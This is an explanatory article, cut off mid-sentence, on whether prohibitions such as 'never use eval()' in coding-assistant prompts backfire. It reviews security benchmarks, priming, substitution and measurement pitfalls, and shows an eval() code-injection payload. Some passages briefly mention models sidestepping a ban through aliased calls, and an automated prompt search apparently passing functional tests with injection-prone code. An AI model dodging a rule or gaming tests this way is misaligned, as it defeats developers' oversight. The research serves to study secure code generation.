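# Do rules such as "never use eval()" make AI models write more insecure code?

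## What is a prohibition in a coding prompt, and what counts as backfire?

AI coding assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot write software from descriptions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. Developers steer these assistants with written instructions, and many of the security instructions are *prohibitions*, which name something the model must not do or use. A typical one is "never use `eval()`". In Python, JavaScript and several other languages, `eval()` runs a piece of text as program code.

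A rule such as "never use `eval()`" can work for or against safer code. It should make the code safer when the model obeys it and no worse when the model ignores it. But the rule also puts the name `eval()` into the prompt, which can make that name more likely to appear in the answer. Experiments are needed to show whether this effect ever outweighs the ban.

Developers can ask for the same thing in other ways. A *positive instruction* tells the model what to do, such as "parse input with a JSON parser" (JSON is a common text format for data). A *security reminder* asks for secure code without naming a particular function.

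### How a rule reaches the model

A developer can put a rule in the request itself, in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation), or in a *rule file*, a text file of standing instructions that a coding tool adds to the model's prompt. Wiz, a cloud-security company, lists CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex, and "Cursor rules" for Cursor. Rules in these files also apply to later conversations. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that the files "silently steer every future generation" and advises teams to review changes to them as strictly as changes to their build systems.

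Rule files also apply a prohibition to tasks unrelated to the ones that prompted it. *Secure Vibe Coding* (Huang, Harkati and colleagues, 2025), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, offers a template for Cursor rules whose header matches every file in the project and turns on the `alwaysApply` setting. With that header, the model would receive a rule about `eval()` even when asked to change the colour of a button.

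A language model receives the system prompt, the rule file and the request as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Markers separate the parts, and the model has been trained to treat some parts as instructions. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model calculates again from the longer text. Many current models write out some reasoning before the code. They generate this reasoning in the same way, so it also affects what follows.

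Suppose a half-written program has reached `answer =`. The model might continue with `eval` or with the name of a safer function, each with some probability. A rule thousands of tokens earlier can only shift those probabilities. Nothing in the process blocks the word or compares the finished code with the rule. A developer can add a separate program to do either, but then the program, rather than the prompt, enforces the ban.

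A prohibition can make a model less or more likely to write the prohibited word or pattern. *Suppression* is a decrease in that probability caused by the instruction, and *priming* is an increase caused by mentioning the word or pattern in the prompt. "Never use `eval()`" could have both effects at once, and the developer would see only the net result.

The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a program with `eval()` on one run and one without it on the next. Judging a rule's effect therefore requires measuring how often the forbidden pattern appears across many programs. Any comparison starts from the *baseline rate*, which is how often the pattern appears when the prompt contains no rule about it.

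### What is wrong with eval()

The danger is easiest to see in a calculator. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BAXBENCH*, asked 11 language models to write the server side of 28 small web applications in 14 programming frameworks, 392 tasks in all, and then attacked the programs that resulted. One of the applications receives a sum as text, such as `1 + 2*3`, and has to send back the answer, `7`. In Python a model can do nearly all of that in one line. Here is a condensed version of the kind of program that Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, produced:

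```python
@app.post("/calculator")
def calculate(request: Calculation):
    answer = eval(request.expression)
    return {"result": str(answer)}
```

The program works. It also runs anything else a visitor cares to send. Vero and colleagues submitted this in place of a sum:

```python
__import__('subprocess').check_output(['whoami']).decode()
```

Python loaded its module for starting other programs, ran the system command `whoami`, which prints the name of the current user account, and returned the output as the result of the calculation. The output was `root`, the account with full control of the machine. On a real server, an attacker would replace `whoami` with a command that copies the database or installs a back door. Plain arithmetic can also do harm. The value of the valid Python expression `10**10**10` has ten billion digits, so trying to compute it may leave the server with no memory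 or time for other users.

Security specialists classify such flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (*CWE*), a public, numbered catalogue of types of software weakness. The calculator's main flaw is CWE-94, code injection, which means the program builds code from outside input without neutralising the parts that could change what the code does. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the catalogue, ranked code injection the eleventh most dangerous software weakness of 2024.

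The attackers could inject code into 46% of the working calculators whose prompts had contained no security reminder. This percentage is a *vulnerability rate*, the share of generated programs in which a stated test or analyser finds a security weakness. The test has to be stated because different tests give different results. Vero and colleagues ran a commercial analyser, Snyk Code, on 237 working programs by OpenAI's o1, and it missed 64 that their own attacks had broken.

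A vulnerability rate also doesn't measure how often models use `eval()`. A program can call `eval()` and still resist the attack if it first checks that the input contains only digits and arithmetic signs. Nor does the string "eval" in a program prove that it calls the function. After a prompt with security instructions, Qwen2.5 72B wrote a secure calculator that never calls `eval()`, though its central function is named `safe_eval`.

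That secure program does work that the one-line solution skips. It breaks the expression into parts with Python's own parser, goes through them one by one, carries out addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and rejects everything else. Secure programs were about 5% longer in tokens than insecure ones across the whole benchmark, and 15% longer for the calculator.

Rules against `eval()` could often name a well-known safe alternative in Python, `ast.literal_eval()`. It reads text that spells out a plain value, such as a number, a list or a dictionary (a set of labelled values), and runs no code. It is a good replacement in a program that has to turn the text `[1, 2, 3]` into a list, although extremely large or deeply nested input can still crash the program. But it stops with an error on `1 + 2*3`, because that text is a calculation and not a plain value. A model that followed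 the instruction "use `ast.literal_eval()` instead of `eval()`" would therefore write a calculator that fails on ordinary arithmetic. A JSON parser fails on the same text for the same reason. The prohibition fits both tasks, but the right replacement depends on what the program is for, which complicates any comparison between telling a model what to avoid and telling it what to do.

In tasks open to code injection, the baseline vulnerability rate, measured without a reminder, was 81% for Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It rounded to zero for OpenAI's o3-mini and for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also varied by Python framework, with the flaw appearing in 48% of working Django programs and 9% of working Flask programs. These models are now well out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about today's assistants, but baseline rates affect what any experiment on prohibitions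 can detect. If a model almost never uses `eval()`, a rule against it can barely reduce that use, so any visible change would be an increase. If a model uses it most of the time, the rule could reduce that use much more than it could increase it.

### Prohibitions in published guidance

Bans on named functions are ordinary professional advice. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for the security of open-source software, publishes sample instructions for developers to paste into their rule files. The line for Python is "do not use exec/eval on user input and prefer safe APIs". (`exec()` is a related function that runs whole statements, and an API here is a ready-made function or library.) The sample also includes instructions to avoid `gets`, a notoriously unsafe C function, and never to include passwords or keys in code.

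The article by Huang and colleagues contains a weaker and a stronger version of the ban. Its list of example rules includes "Avoid as much as possible using unsafe functions like 'exec' or 'eval'". Its template gives `eval()` as an example of behaviour that a rule file should mark as "strictly forbidden, regardless of context".

These rules differ in what counts as a breach. A program that calls `eval()` on fixed text written by the programmer breaks the strict version but not OpenSSF's, which covers only user input. Whether it breaks the "as much as possible" version is debatable. OpenSSF's line also includes a positive instruction, "prefer safe APIs", so if an experiment found that the line helped, researchers could not attribute the benefit to the prohibition alone.

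OpenSSF says its recommendations rest on expert opinion and on advice in the literature, and it invites experiments. It also warns that developers who paste in irrelevant parts of the sample may get superfluous or even incorrect code, because the model adds defenses against attacks that cannot happen. That concern applies to instructions in general and differs from the worry that a ban on `eval()` might produce more `eval()`.

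Wiz publishes ready-made security rules for several languages and most of the popular coding tools. It starts its case for them with the weaknesses that researchers find most often in AI-written code, including code injection. Wiz notes a bias in these findings, because most studies look for the weaknesses on MITRE's list of the most dangerous.

### How often models write insecure code by default

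The models have improved since the BaxBench calculators, but insecure code remains common. Veracode (2026), which sells software security testing, examined 18 models in October 2026 and found vulnerable code in 38% of tasks, down from 44% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first, with secure code in 73% of tasks, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite came last with 44%. These are close to true default rates because Veracode tests the bare models, outside any coding tool and with no security-specific prompting, according to the July edition of the same series, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026).

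Results varied widely by type of weakness. Models avoided weak cryptography in 87% of the relevant tasks and SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, in 84%. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's text becomes part of a web page, in only 18%, and the forging of log entries in 13%. These four figures average about 50%, well below the overall 62%, so they probably come from a wider pool of models than the 18 in the ranking. The four weaknesses did not include code injection, so Veracode's figures don't provide a baseline rate for `eval()`. Veracode also benefits commercially if people believe that AI code needs scanning.

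Full coding agents, which work inside a project and can run commands, also write insecure code. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports a test by the security company Endor Labs on real, complex software projects. GPT-6 Astra, working through OpenAI's Codex, produced a working solution in 82.1% of tasks, but a solution that also passed hidden security tests in only 34.1%. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored 87.2% and 36.9%. About 58% of each agent's working solutions therefore failed the security tests. The tasks were hard by design, since each involved code that had once needed a security fix. The prompt also asked for security best practices, so the results don't show how the agents perform without a security reminder.

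### Backfire, non-compliance and substitution

In an invented example, a model writes the calculator 1,000 times with no rule in the prompt, and 100 of the programs call `eval()`, so the baseline rate is 10%. The developer then adds "never use `eval()`" to the prompt and has the model write another 1,000.

If 40 of the new programs call `eval()`, the rule has worked, though imperfectly. If 100 do, it has made no difference. If 160 do, the rule has *backfired*, meaning the forbidden pattern appears more often with the rule than without it.

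All three outcomes include *non-compliance*, which means that the pattern still appears despite the rule, whether or not the rule lowered its rate. A developer who finds `eval()` in a program after forbidding it has found non-compliance, but would also find it 40 times in 1,000 with a rule that had removed most of the problem. To tell whether 40, 100 or 160 is an improvement, we need the count without the rule. Reports of the form "I banned it and the model used it anyway" lack that count, so even a large number of them can't show whether the rule helped or backfired.

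A lower count of `eval()` doesn't necessarily mean safer code, because of *substitution*, where the model replaces the named function with another that has the same weakness. In the calculator, it might write `exec("answer = " + expression, scope)`, which also runs the visitor's text as code. OpenSSF's wording covers this case by naming both functions, but no list of names is complete. For example, `sympify()`, a function in the popular Python mathematics library SymPy, calls `eval()` internally to turn text into a formula.

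In the earlier case, the rule cut the number of programs using `eval()` from 100 to 40 out of 1,000. If 70 of the others now use `exec()` on the visitor's input, where none did before, and none of these programs checks its input first, 110 are open to attack, compared with 100 without the rule. The model is writing more insecure code, but the rule has not backfired, because the function it names has become rarer. An experiment that searched the programs only for `eval()` would record a 60% improvement.

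## What happens to insecure code when the prompt forbids it?

To test the rule "never use `eval()`" directly, researchers would give a model the same programming tasks under three prompts: one with no rule, one that forbids `eval()` by name, and one that tells the model what to use instead. They would count the calls to `eval()` under each prompt and check for substitutes such as `exec()`. Searches of research preprints found no experiment of this kind for `eval()` or any other named function. A company or developer may have run one and published it elsewhere.

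Researchers have tested broader instructions, some asking only for secure code and others naming a type of weakness to avoid. The results show whether such instructions make code safer overall. But a model could respond well to "avoid code injection" and badly to "never use `eval()`", because only the second contains a word the model might then use in its code.

Some evidence on rules about particular coding habits also comes from outside security. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models complied more than 99% of the time with rules that matched what they would have done anyway. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against their habits, such as writing a web component's styling directly into its code. These figures measure how often models broke the rules, with no baseline rate for comparison.

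### A one-sentence ban on vulnerabilities

The most mixed results come from codebases with misleading names. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents complete Python files whose variable and function names suggested that a risky approach was fine, for instance by describing stored data as trusted. They then repeated the tasks after adding a one-sentence instruction to the prompt to avoid generating code with CWE vulnerabilities. The instruction was phrased as a prohibition but named no particular weakness or function.

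Chang and colleagues ran ten models in each of three coding tools (OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex), for 30 combinations. Two scanners checked the finished programs for the weakness that the names in each file encouraged. The four weaknesses were cross-site scripting, weak cryptography, command injection (where an attacker's text becomes part of an operating-system command) and unsafe deserialization (where a program rebuilds objects from stored data in a way that lets the data run code).

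With the added sentence, the share of programs containing the weakness fell in 13 combinations, rose in 15 and stayed the same in two. The average over all 30 fell from 22.3% to 19.2%.

Two combinations account for nearly all of that fall. In OpenCode, Google's Gemma 4 31B fell from 75% to 30%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 40% to zero on weak cryptography, the only weakness tested for that combination. The average across the other 28 combinations fell from 19.8% to 19.5%. The tool also seems to have mattered. The average fell from 29.8% to 20.9% in OpenCode and from 15.3% to 14.9% in Codex, but stayed at 21.9% in Claude Code.

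The sentence had very little effect on average for most of these agents, and 13 of the 15 rises were of five percentage points or less. The largest rise was for Gemma 4 26B in OpenCode, from 47.5% to 62.5%. Those percentages fit 19 flawed programs in 40 without the sentence and 25 in 40 with it, a difference that chance alone could produce.

The results for unsafe deserialization are the most relevant to `eval()` because the two dangers are similar. Python's usual tool for deserialization, `pickle`, can run code hidden in the data it loads, and a model can use it in a single call. The average rate of this weakness rose slightly with the added sentence, from 28.2% to 29.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code produced the weakness in every program, with or without the sentence.

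Some agents improved on one weakness while getting worse on another. Chang and colleagues also tried the sentence in other tools, using the model Qwen 3.5 27B throughout. In Aider, cross-site scripting fell from 63.3% to 6.7% while unsafe deserialization rose from 27.5% to 37.5%. In OpenHands, weak cryptography fell from 25% to 5% while unsafe deserialization rose from 20% to 50%. The overall rate fell in both tools, so it doesn't reveal the rise in unsafe deserialization.

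Chang and colleagues think the sentence often failed because it didn't conflict with the misleading names. An agent can agree to avoid vulnerabilities and still use `pickle` if everything in the file suggests that the data is safe. By that reasoning, "never use `pickle`" might have worked better because it doesn't let the agent decide that this case is an exception, but they did not test such a rule.

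### An instruction that named integer overflow

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave five models, all now old, 50 tasks in security-sensitive areas such as memory handling and passwords. They then ran the same tasks again with a prompt that named a specific weakness, telling the models to guard against integer overflow, apply security best practices and produce production-ready code.

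An integer overflow happens when a calculation gives a number too big for the space reserved for it, so that the number wraps round to a much smaller one. The typical case in this study was a line of C:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line reserves memory for `n` whole numbers. If `n` is huge, the multiplication can wrap around, so the program reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of it. The safe version first checks that `n` is small enough.

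The average vulnerability rate fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, or ten fewer flawed programs out of 250. Mistral Large improved most, from 66% to 54%, and GPT-4o went from 66% to 58%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell by two points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's did not change. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 68% to 70%, a difference of one program, since each model wrote one program for each of 50 tasks.

The improvement came mainly in passwords and cryptography. Memory-allocation flaws stayed essentially the same in all five models, even though the instruction had named the error behind many of them. This looks like simple non-compliance, with any suppression or priming too weak to show. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the habit is too ingrained by training for an instruction to change. The models could often recognize the flaws, however. When Blain and Noiseux asked them to review 89 of their own flawed programs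 for security, they spotted the flaw in 70.

The rates may be too high. They come from an analyser that Blain and Noiseux's own company develops, which flagged 162 of the 250 original programs, while two standard scanners together flagged only 19. Blain and Noiseux say that ordinary scanners can't detect this kind of arithmetic error, and six of the seven flagged programs they chose to attack were exploitable. But their analyser treats the multiplication as a 32-bit calculation. Most current machines do it in 64 bits, where an ordinary positive 32-bit `n` can't overflow it, so some of the models may have left out a check that would have made no difference.

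### A high rate with no baseline beside it

A high vulnerability rate under a security prompt does not by itself show that the prompt made the code less secure. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) found security flaws in 23% of the Python programs that leading models wrote when asked for secure, production-quality code. In 12.7% of cases, the program was flawed but passed its functional tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have accepted it.

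Einstein and colleagues also measured the baseline rate, without the request, but they show it only in a bar chart without numbers. They say the security prompts reduced flaws less than their own method did, which suggests that the prompts lowered the rate rather than raised it.

The 23% may measure the effect of a security reminder rather than a list of things to avoid. Einstein and colleagues describe the fuller prompt as giving the model information about the weakness under test. The printed version tells the model to disable debugging traces but names no other weakness. It also asks for secure production code and warns that a CWE analysis will follow.

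Even the plain condition included security advice, because Einstein and colleagues had a model add phrases such as "ensure input is properly sanitized" to the tasks themselves. They also kept only tasks that had already produced at least one flawed program, so the 23% rate applies to unusually difficult tasks.

One method searches for a better system prompt automatically. A model writes code using the current prompt, a scanner lists the flaws, and a second model reads the list and rewrites the prompt. The software keeps the versions that produce fewer flaws and repeats the process. The resulting prompts reduced the number of flawed programs by up to 48%, and the code still passed almost as many tests.

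The two exceptions to that improvement were missing authentication and code injection, the category that covers `eval()`. Einstein and colleagues suspect that the search, which had access to the functional tests, found a way of passing them that is prone to injection.

Another of their comparisons is relevant to priming, the idea that merely mentioning a weakness makes models produce it. They wrote some tasks directly from CWE descriptions and removed every mention of attacks and vulnerabilities from others. Models wrote more flawed code for the tasks without these mentions, which is the opposite of what priming would produce. However, the rewriting also steered tasks towards particular software libraries, which may have affected the result.

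### Requests that made code much safer

The largest improvements are in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on 142 tasks in each of C++, Java and Python. The share of safe programs rose from 21.8% when the prompt didn't mention security to 84.3% when it asked for secure code.

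Xu and colleagues then tried a method they call BRACE, which works out what could go wrong before any code exists:

1. A separate model reads the task and lists the weaknesses that a program for it might contain.
2. Software checks the list against the CWE catalogue and adds the official descriptions and remedies.
3. The coding model receives the task with this text attached, along with an instruction to apply the remedies and avoid the weaknesses.

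That raised the safe share to 95.4%. It improved on the simple request for every model in every language.

The starting rate of 21.8% is far below what these models would achieve in ordinary use. Many of the tasks call for something unsafe. One tells the model to copy a sentence into a space of ten characters with `strcpy`, a C function that doesn't check whether the text fits, so a model that follows the instruction writes a vulnerable program. Xu and colleagues also switched off the models' optional reasoning. The jump to 84.3% partly measures how readily a model will override an unsafe request when told that security matters.

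The `strcpy` task roughly resembles the `eval()` rule because both name a dangerous function in the prompt, though the task orders the model to use it. With BRACE's guidance attached, the model in Xu and colleagues' example shortened the text and used `strncpy`, a function that stops at a set length, with the extra line needed to make it safe. The model therefore dropped `strcpy` even though the prompt named it. The example can't show whether naming `strcpy` made the model more likely to use it, because every version of the task included the name.

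Xu and colleagues also tested whether naming weaknesses helps without advice on how to fix them, using four smaller open-weight models. When the models received only the task, 17.8% of their programs were safe. Asking for secure code raised that to 33.9%. Giving the models just the catalogue numbers and names of up to three likely weaknesses, with no descriptions or remedies, raised it to 88%, and the full guidance raised it to 91.2%.

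This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that mentioning a weakness makes a model more likely to produce it. Nearly all of the benefit came from naming the weaknesses to avoid, though they had to be relevant to the task. When Xu and colleagues picked the weaknesses at random, and included their descriptions and remedies, only 44.2% of programs were safe. Even these irrelevant warnings did no worse on average than the plain request.

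This may not hold for `eval()`, because a function's name is part of the code itself. The name of a weakness describes a kind of mistake, which a program can contain without containing any of those words.

In C++ and Java, code was safest when the prompt listed three to five weaknesses to avoid, and became less safe as the list grew. With 100 weaknesses listed, fewer than 40% of the C++ programs were safe. The long list lost most of the benefit, but that rate was still well above the near-zero rate with no list.

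Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the four models, wrote fewer safe Python programs when asked for secure code: 29 out of 142, compared with 36 when it received only the task. The other 11 combinations of model and language all improved. Gemma wrote safe Python 75.4% of the time when its prompt named likely weaknesses, so warnings in themselves can't have been the problem. In C++, it wrote safe code 86.6% of the time with the names alone and 57% of the time with the full guidance.

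All these figures depend on a small AI model that Xu and colleagues trained to label code safe or unsafe. Its labels matched human labels on 83.8% of the 142 generated Python programs they checked. An error rate of about one in six couldn't have produced a jump from 22% to 84% by itself, but the smaller differences are less certain.

### Does safer code still work?

Xu and colleagues checked whether asking for secure code breaks the program, using 119 tasks with functional and security tests rather than an AI judge. Six open-weight models made ten attempts at each task. When the prompt didn't mention security, they produced at least one program that passed both kinds of test for 49.7% of tasks. Asking for secure code raised this to 61.9%, and BRACE raised it to 69.6%. The share of tasks with at least one working program, secure or not, fell from 81.1% to 80.8% with the request and to 78.9%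 with BRACE. Gemma 3 4B again gained nothing from the request, passing both kinds of test on 30.3% of tasks with or without it.

The cost was clearer on BaxBench, the set of web applications that includes the calculator. Xu and colleagues tried it with one model, Gemma 4 31B, which had one attempt at each application:

| Prompt | Working | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 65.9% | 39.3% | 33.8% |
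| Request for secure code | 64.6% | 44.8% | 37.3% |
| Likely weaknesses, with remedies | 62.0% | 50.7% | 42.2% |

With the guidance, fewer applications worked, but more were both working and secure. In JavaScript, however, asking for secure code made more applications secure but reduced the share that worked from 59.8% to 54.5%, and the share that passed both tests stayed at 34.8%.

According to Andročec's summary in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), a general security reminder helped reasoning models but not the others in the original BaxBench experiment by Vero and colleagues. Andročec also cites a study of five models in which security prompts changed the types of weakness that appeared without significantly reducing the total. That pattern would fit substitution on a larger scale, with one kind of flaw replacing another.

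### Complete applications

Andročec's own experiment comes closer to how developers use these tools now. He wrote 100 specifications for web applications and had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, build each one twice. The second time, the prompt included a paragraph of security requirements. Most of these were positive instructions, such as using parameterised queries, which keep a visitor's text separate from the database command. Two were prohibitions, one against showing internal errors to visitors and the other against putting passwords or keys in the code.

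The paragraph reduced the average number of scanner warnings from 20.1 per application to 13.5, and the two tools improved by similar amounts. Serious warnings about code the agents had written themselves fell from 103 to 54. Much of the overall improvement was in settings that are easy to get right when requested, such as the security headers a site sends to the browser. Since Andročec compared the whole paragraph with no paragraph, the experiment can't show what the two prohibitions contributed.

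Applications usually rely on packages, which are ready-made code that other people publish. Scanners check these packages against public lists of known flaws, and serious warnings about them rose from 198 to 344. This increase outweighed the improvement in the agents' own code, so total serious warnings rose from 301 to 398.

The paragraph had told the agents to follow the OWASP Top 10, a list of common security problems in web applications that includes vulnerable packages, yet vulnerable packages increased. Priming is an unlikely explanation, because the cause is visible in the applications. To satisfy the requirements, the agents installed about twice as many packages, and many added login systems to applications that had no users. The paragraph asked for passwords to be protected with "bcrypt or Argon2", and the `bcrypt` package was one of the three that brought in all the new serious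 warnings.

Among the JavaScript applications, where Andročec could make the comparison, the number of serious warnings per package did not rise. The 12 applications that used only alternatives such as `bcryptjs` for these jobs had no serious package warnings, while 67 others averaged 5.1 each. Twelve is a small group, and the agents chose the packages themselves, but the result suggests that naming a suitable package in the prompt might have avoided most of the problem.

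These agents started from scratch, so the requirements could shape every default. Instructions seem to do less in existing projects. SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for real open-source software, tested hints about the relevant vulnerability. Andročec reports that the hints did not solve the problem and that only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure. The Endor Labs test also used existing projects, and most working solutions failed its security tests even though the prompt asked for best practices. However, that test had no baseline.

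### The results side by side

A lower figure in the table's last column always means safer code, so the table gives Xu and colleagues' results as the share of programs that were not safe. The studies' tasks and tests differ too much to compare their results.

| Study | Instruction | Models | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Avoid CWE vulnerabilities | 10 models in 3 tools | Programs with the weakness that misleading names encouraged | 22.3% | 19.2% |
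| Chang and colleagues | Avoid CWE vulnerabilities | Same | Unsafe deserialization only | 28.2% | 29.8% |
| Blain and Noiseux | Follow best practices and guard against integer overflow | 5 older models | Flawed programs | 64.8% | 60.8% |
| Einstein and colleagues | Write secure production code | Leading models of early 2026 | Flawed programs | No figure printed | 23% |
| Xu and colleagues | Write secure code | 6 commercial models | Programs not safe | 78.2% | 15.7% |
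| Xu and colleagues | Avoid the likely weaknesses, with remedies | 6 commercial models | Programs not safe | 78.2% | 4.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Write secure code | 4 open-weight models | Programs not safe | 82.2% | 66.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Names of the likely weaknesses only | 4 open-weight models | Programs not safe | 82.2% | 12.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Write secure code | Gemma 3 4B | Python programs not safe | 74.6% | 79.6% |
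| Andročec | A paragraph of security requirements | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Scanner warnings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |

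## How can a test tell backfire from noise or miscounting?

In some of these experiments, models wrote more flawed code with a security instruction than without it. Llama 3.3 70B wrote one extra flawed program in 50, and 15 of the 30 combinations of model and tool that Chang and colleagues tested got worse. The instruction may have caused these increases, but chance, the choice of tasks or counting errors can also produce an increase, and can just as easily hide a real one.

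### False matches on "eval("

The obvious way to count uses of `eval()` is to search each program for the text `eval(`. That search matches all three of these snippets, and none of them calls Python's `eval()`:

```python
numbers = ast.literal_eval(text)
```

```python
model.eval()
```

```python
# Avoid eval() here: the text comes from a visitor.
numbers = json.loads(text)
```

The first calls the safe function that many rules recommend. In the second, `eval()` switches a machine learning model into evaluation mode, according to PyTorch's documentation. In the third, the match is in a comment, which Python ignores.

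False matches can distort the comparison because the rule is likely to make them more common. A model that follows the rule will probably use `ast.literal_eval()` more often, and may add a comment about avoiding `eval()`. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs that read a list from text. Without the rule, 100 call `eval()` and 50 call `ast.literal_eval()`, so a search for `eval(` finds 150. With the rule, 20 call `eval()` and 180 call `ast.literal_eval()`, so the search finds 200. The number of matches rises by a third even though the rule has removed four-fifths of the dangerous calls.

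Programmers who write such searches know about the problem. Debian's *hooks_test.py*, which tests a set of text-based code checks, requires the "no eval" check to match `eval("3 + 4")` and to ignore `literal_eval("{1: 2}")`. It has no test for `model.eval()` or for comments.

Parsing the code avoids all three false matches. Python's own parser turns a program into a syntax tree, which records each function call separately and leaves out comments. This function looks through the tree for calls to something named exactly `eval`:

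```python
def calls_eval(source):
    return any(
        isinstance(node, ast.Call)
        and isinstance(node.func, ast.Name)
        and node.func.id == "eval"
        for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source))
    )
```

It still misses `builtins.eval(text)`, which calls the same function by its full name, and a program that sets `calc = eval` and then calls `calc(text)`. Both are rare in ordinary code, but a researcher should check for them because a model might use them to get around a ban.

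The free scanner *Bandit*, from PyCQA, also works from a syntax tree. Its *blacklist calls* page recommends `ast.literal_eval()` as a safer alternative to `eval()`. Semgrep's *eval-detected* rule skips calls on fixed text, such as `eval("1 + 2")`, so researchers have to state which calls break the rule they are testing before they count them.

Plain text matching is good enough for a warning. Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes a security plugin for Claude Code that searches each edit for strings such as `eval(`, while a separate model does slower reviews to look for subtler problems. The plugin would complicate an experiment because it adds its warning to the model's prompt after the edit, so the model may remove a call it has just written, whether or not the developer's rule is there. Researchers would need to switch the plugin off or treat it as part of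 what they are testing.

### Does the attack work?

Even a perfect count of `eval()` calls would miss cases where the model substitutes another function with the same weakness. Searching for `exec()` too would still miss other such functions. Attacking the code catches these substitutes because an attack succeeds whichever function runs the attacker's text. A study of backfire therefore needs to count both calls to `eval()`, to see whether the rule backfired, and successful attacks, to see whether the code became safer.

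A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a program may block one attack and let another through. But static analysers, which examine code without running it, have worse problems. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web page that should redirect visitors only to addresses at `example.com`. One insecure version checks whether the address contains `.example.com`, so `a.example.com.attack.com` gets through. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, catches this flaw but misses it in a version that first stores `example.com` in a variable.

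Peng and colleagues also print a version that they call secure, and they mistakenly call CodeQL's warning about it a false alarm. The code keeps the last two parts of the address and checks whether they end in `example.com`, so it accepts `attack-example.com`. Running the program with that address, which appears in their own tests, would have exposed the flaw.

Their benchmark does run the programs. Each of its 119 tasks has one set of tests for whether the program works and another for whether it is secure. Each task also includes a secure and an insecure solution, so the researchers can confirm that the security tests distinguish between the two.

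An analyser that misses half of all flaws under every prompt will shrink a real difference but usually won't reverse it. The bigger risk is that a prompt changes the analyser's error rate. If a security rule led a model to store more text in variables, CodeQL might miss more flaws, and the rule would appear to help.

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) found a case where the analyser's result moved in the wrong direction. They tested PromSec, which repeatedly rewrites code and prompts until an analyser finds no more flaws. They reversed the security advice in its input, for instance by changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". The share of programs that CodeQL rated secure rose from 98.5% to 99.4%, while the share that passed tests of both function and security fell from 13.3% to 3.1%.

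Tessa and colleagues say that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. That figure compares the programs an analyser rated secure with the programs that were both secure and working, so much of the gap comes from programs that don't work. Even before the reversed advice, 60% of PromSec's programs did not run correctly. One crashed because it treated a web request as a dictionary. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure, which may have been correct even though the program didn't work.

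### Throwing away broken programs

Researchers also have to decide how to count programs that don't run and requests that produce no code. Leaving them out can make the share of insecure code appear to rise even when the model hasn't written more of it.

Tessa and colleagues also tested SafeCoder, which returned code for 73.4% of requests. When they reworded the instructions as a beginner's questions, it returned code for only 45.7%. CodeQL flagged 8.7% of all attempts before the rewording and 8.4% after it, practically no difference. Among only the attempts that returned code, the figures were 11.9% and 18.4%. A researcher who discarded the empty answers would therefore report that the rewording had made the code much less secure.

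Both calculations are correct. The rate per attempt measures how often a request ends in flawed code, and the rate per program measures how often the code a model produces is flawed. A test needs both, because a rule that made a model refuse half its tasks could halve the use of `eval()` per attempt without improving any program. The two rates can differ widely. For one combination in Chang and colleagues' experiment, the rate was 11% of all attempts but 55% of those the scanners could analyse.

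A ban on `eval()` could easily cause such a gap, because a safe calculator is longer and harder to write than the one-line version that uses `eval()`. If more of the safe programs fail and the researchers discard them, programs with `eval()` make up a larger share of those that remain.

### How large a rise can chance produce?

Even if all the programs were independent, the 95% margin of error on Llama's rise from 68% to 70% would be about 18 percentage points in either direction. Blain and Noiseux describe even the average four-point improvement across their five models as noise.

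Chance would also produce a split like Chang and colleagues' 13 falls and 15 rises if the added sentence had no consistent effect. A sign test ignores the two combinations that did not change and treats each of the other 28 as a coin toss. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 13 to 15 about 85% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.85). The p-value would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the split were 8 to 20 or more uneven.

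The sign test doesn't account for the size of each change, and it assumes that the 28 results are independent, although they involve the same ten models in different tools. It also doesn't rule out real effects in single models, because the split would look the same if the sentence reliably helped half the models and harmed the other half.

Searching many models for ones that a rule harmed makes false alarms more likely. A researcher who tests 30 combinations, each at the 5% level, has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if the rule has no effect and the tests are independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, therefore adjusts for every comparison in the experiment, not only the ones a researcher chooses to report.

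Researchers can work out in advance how many programs they need. To compare a rate of *p*₁ without the rule with a rate of *p*₂ with it, the approximate number of independent programs for each prompt is:

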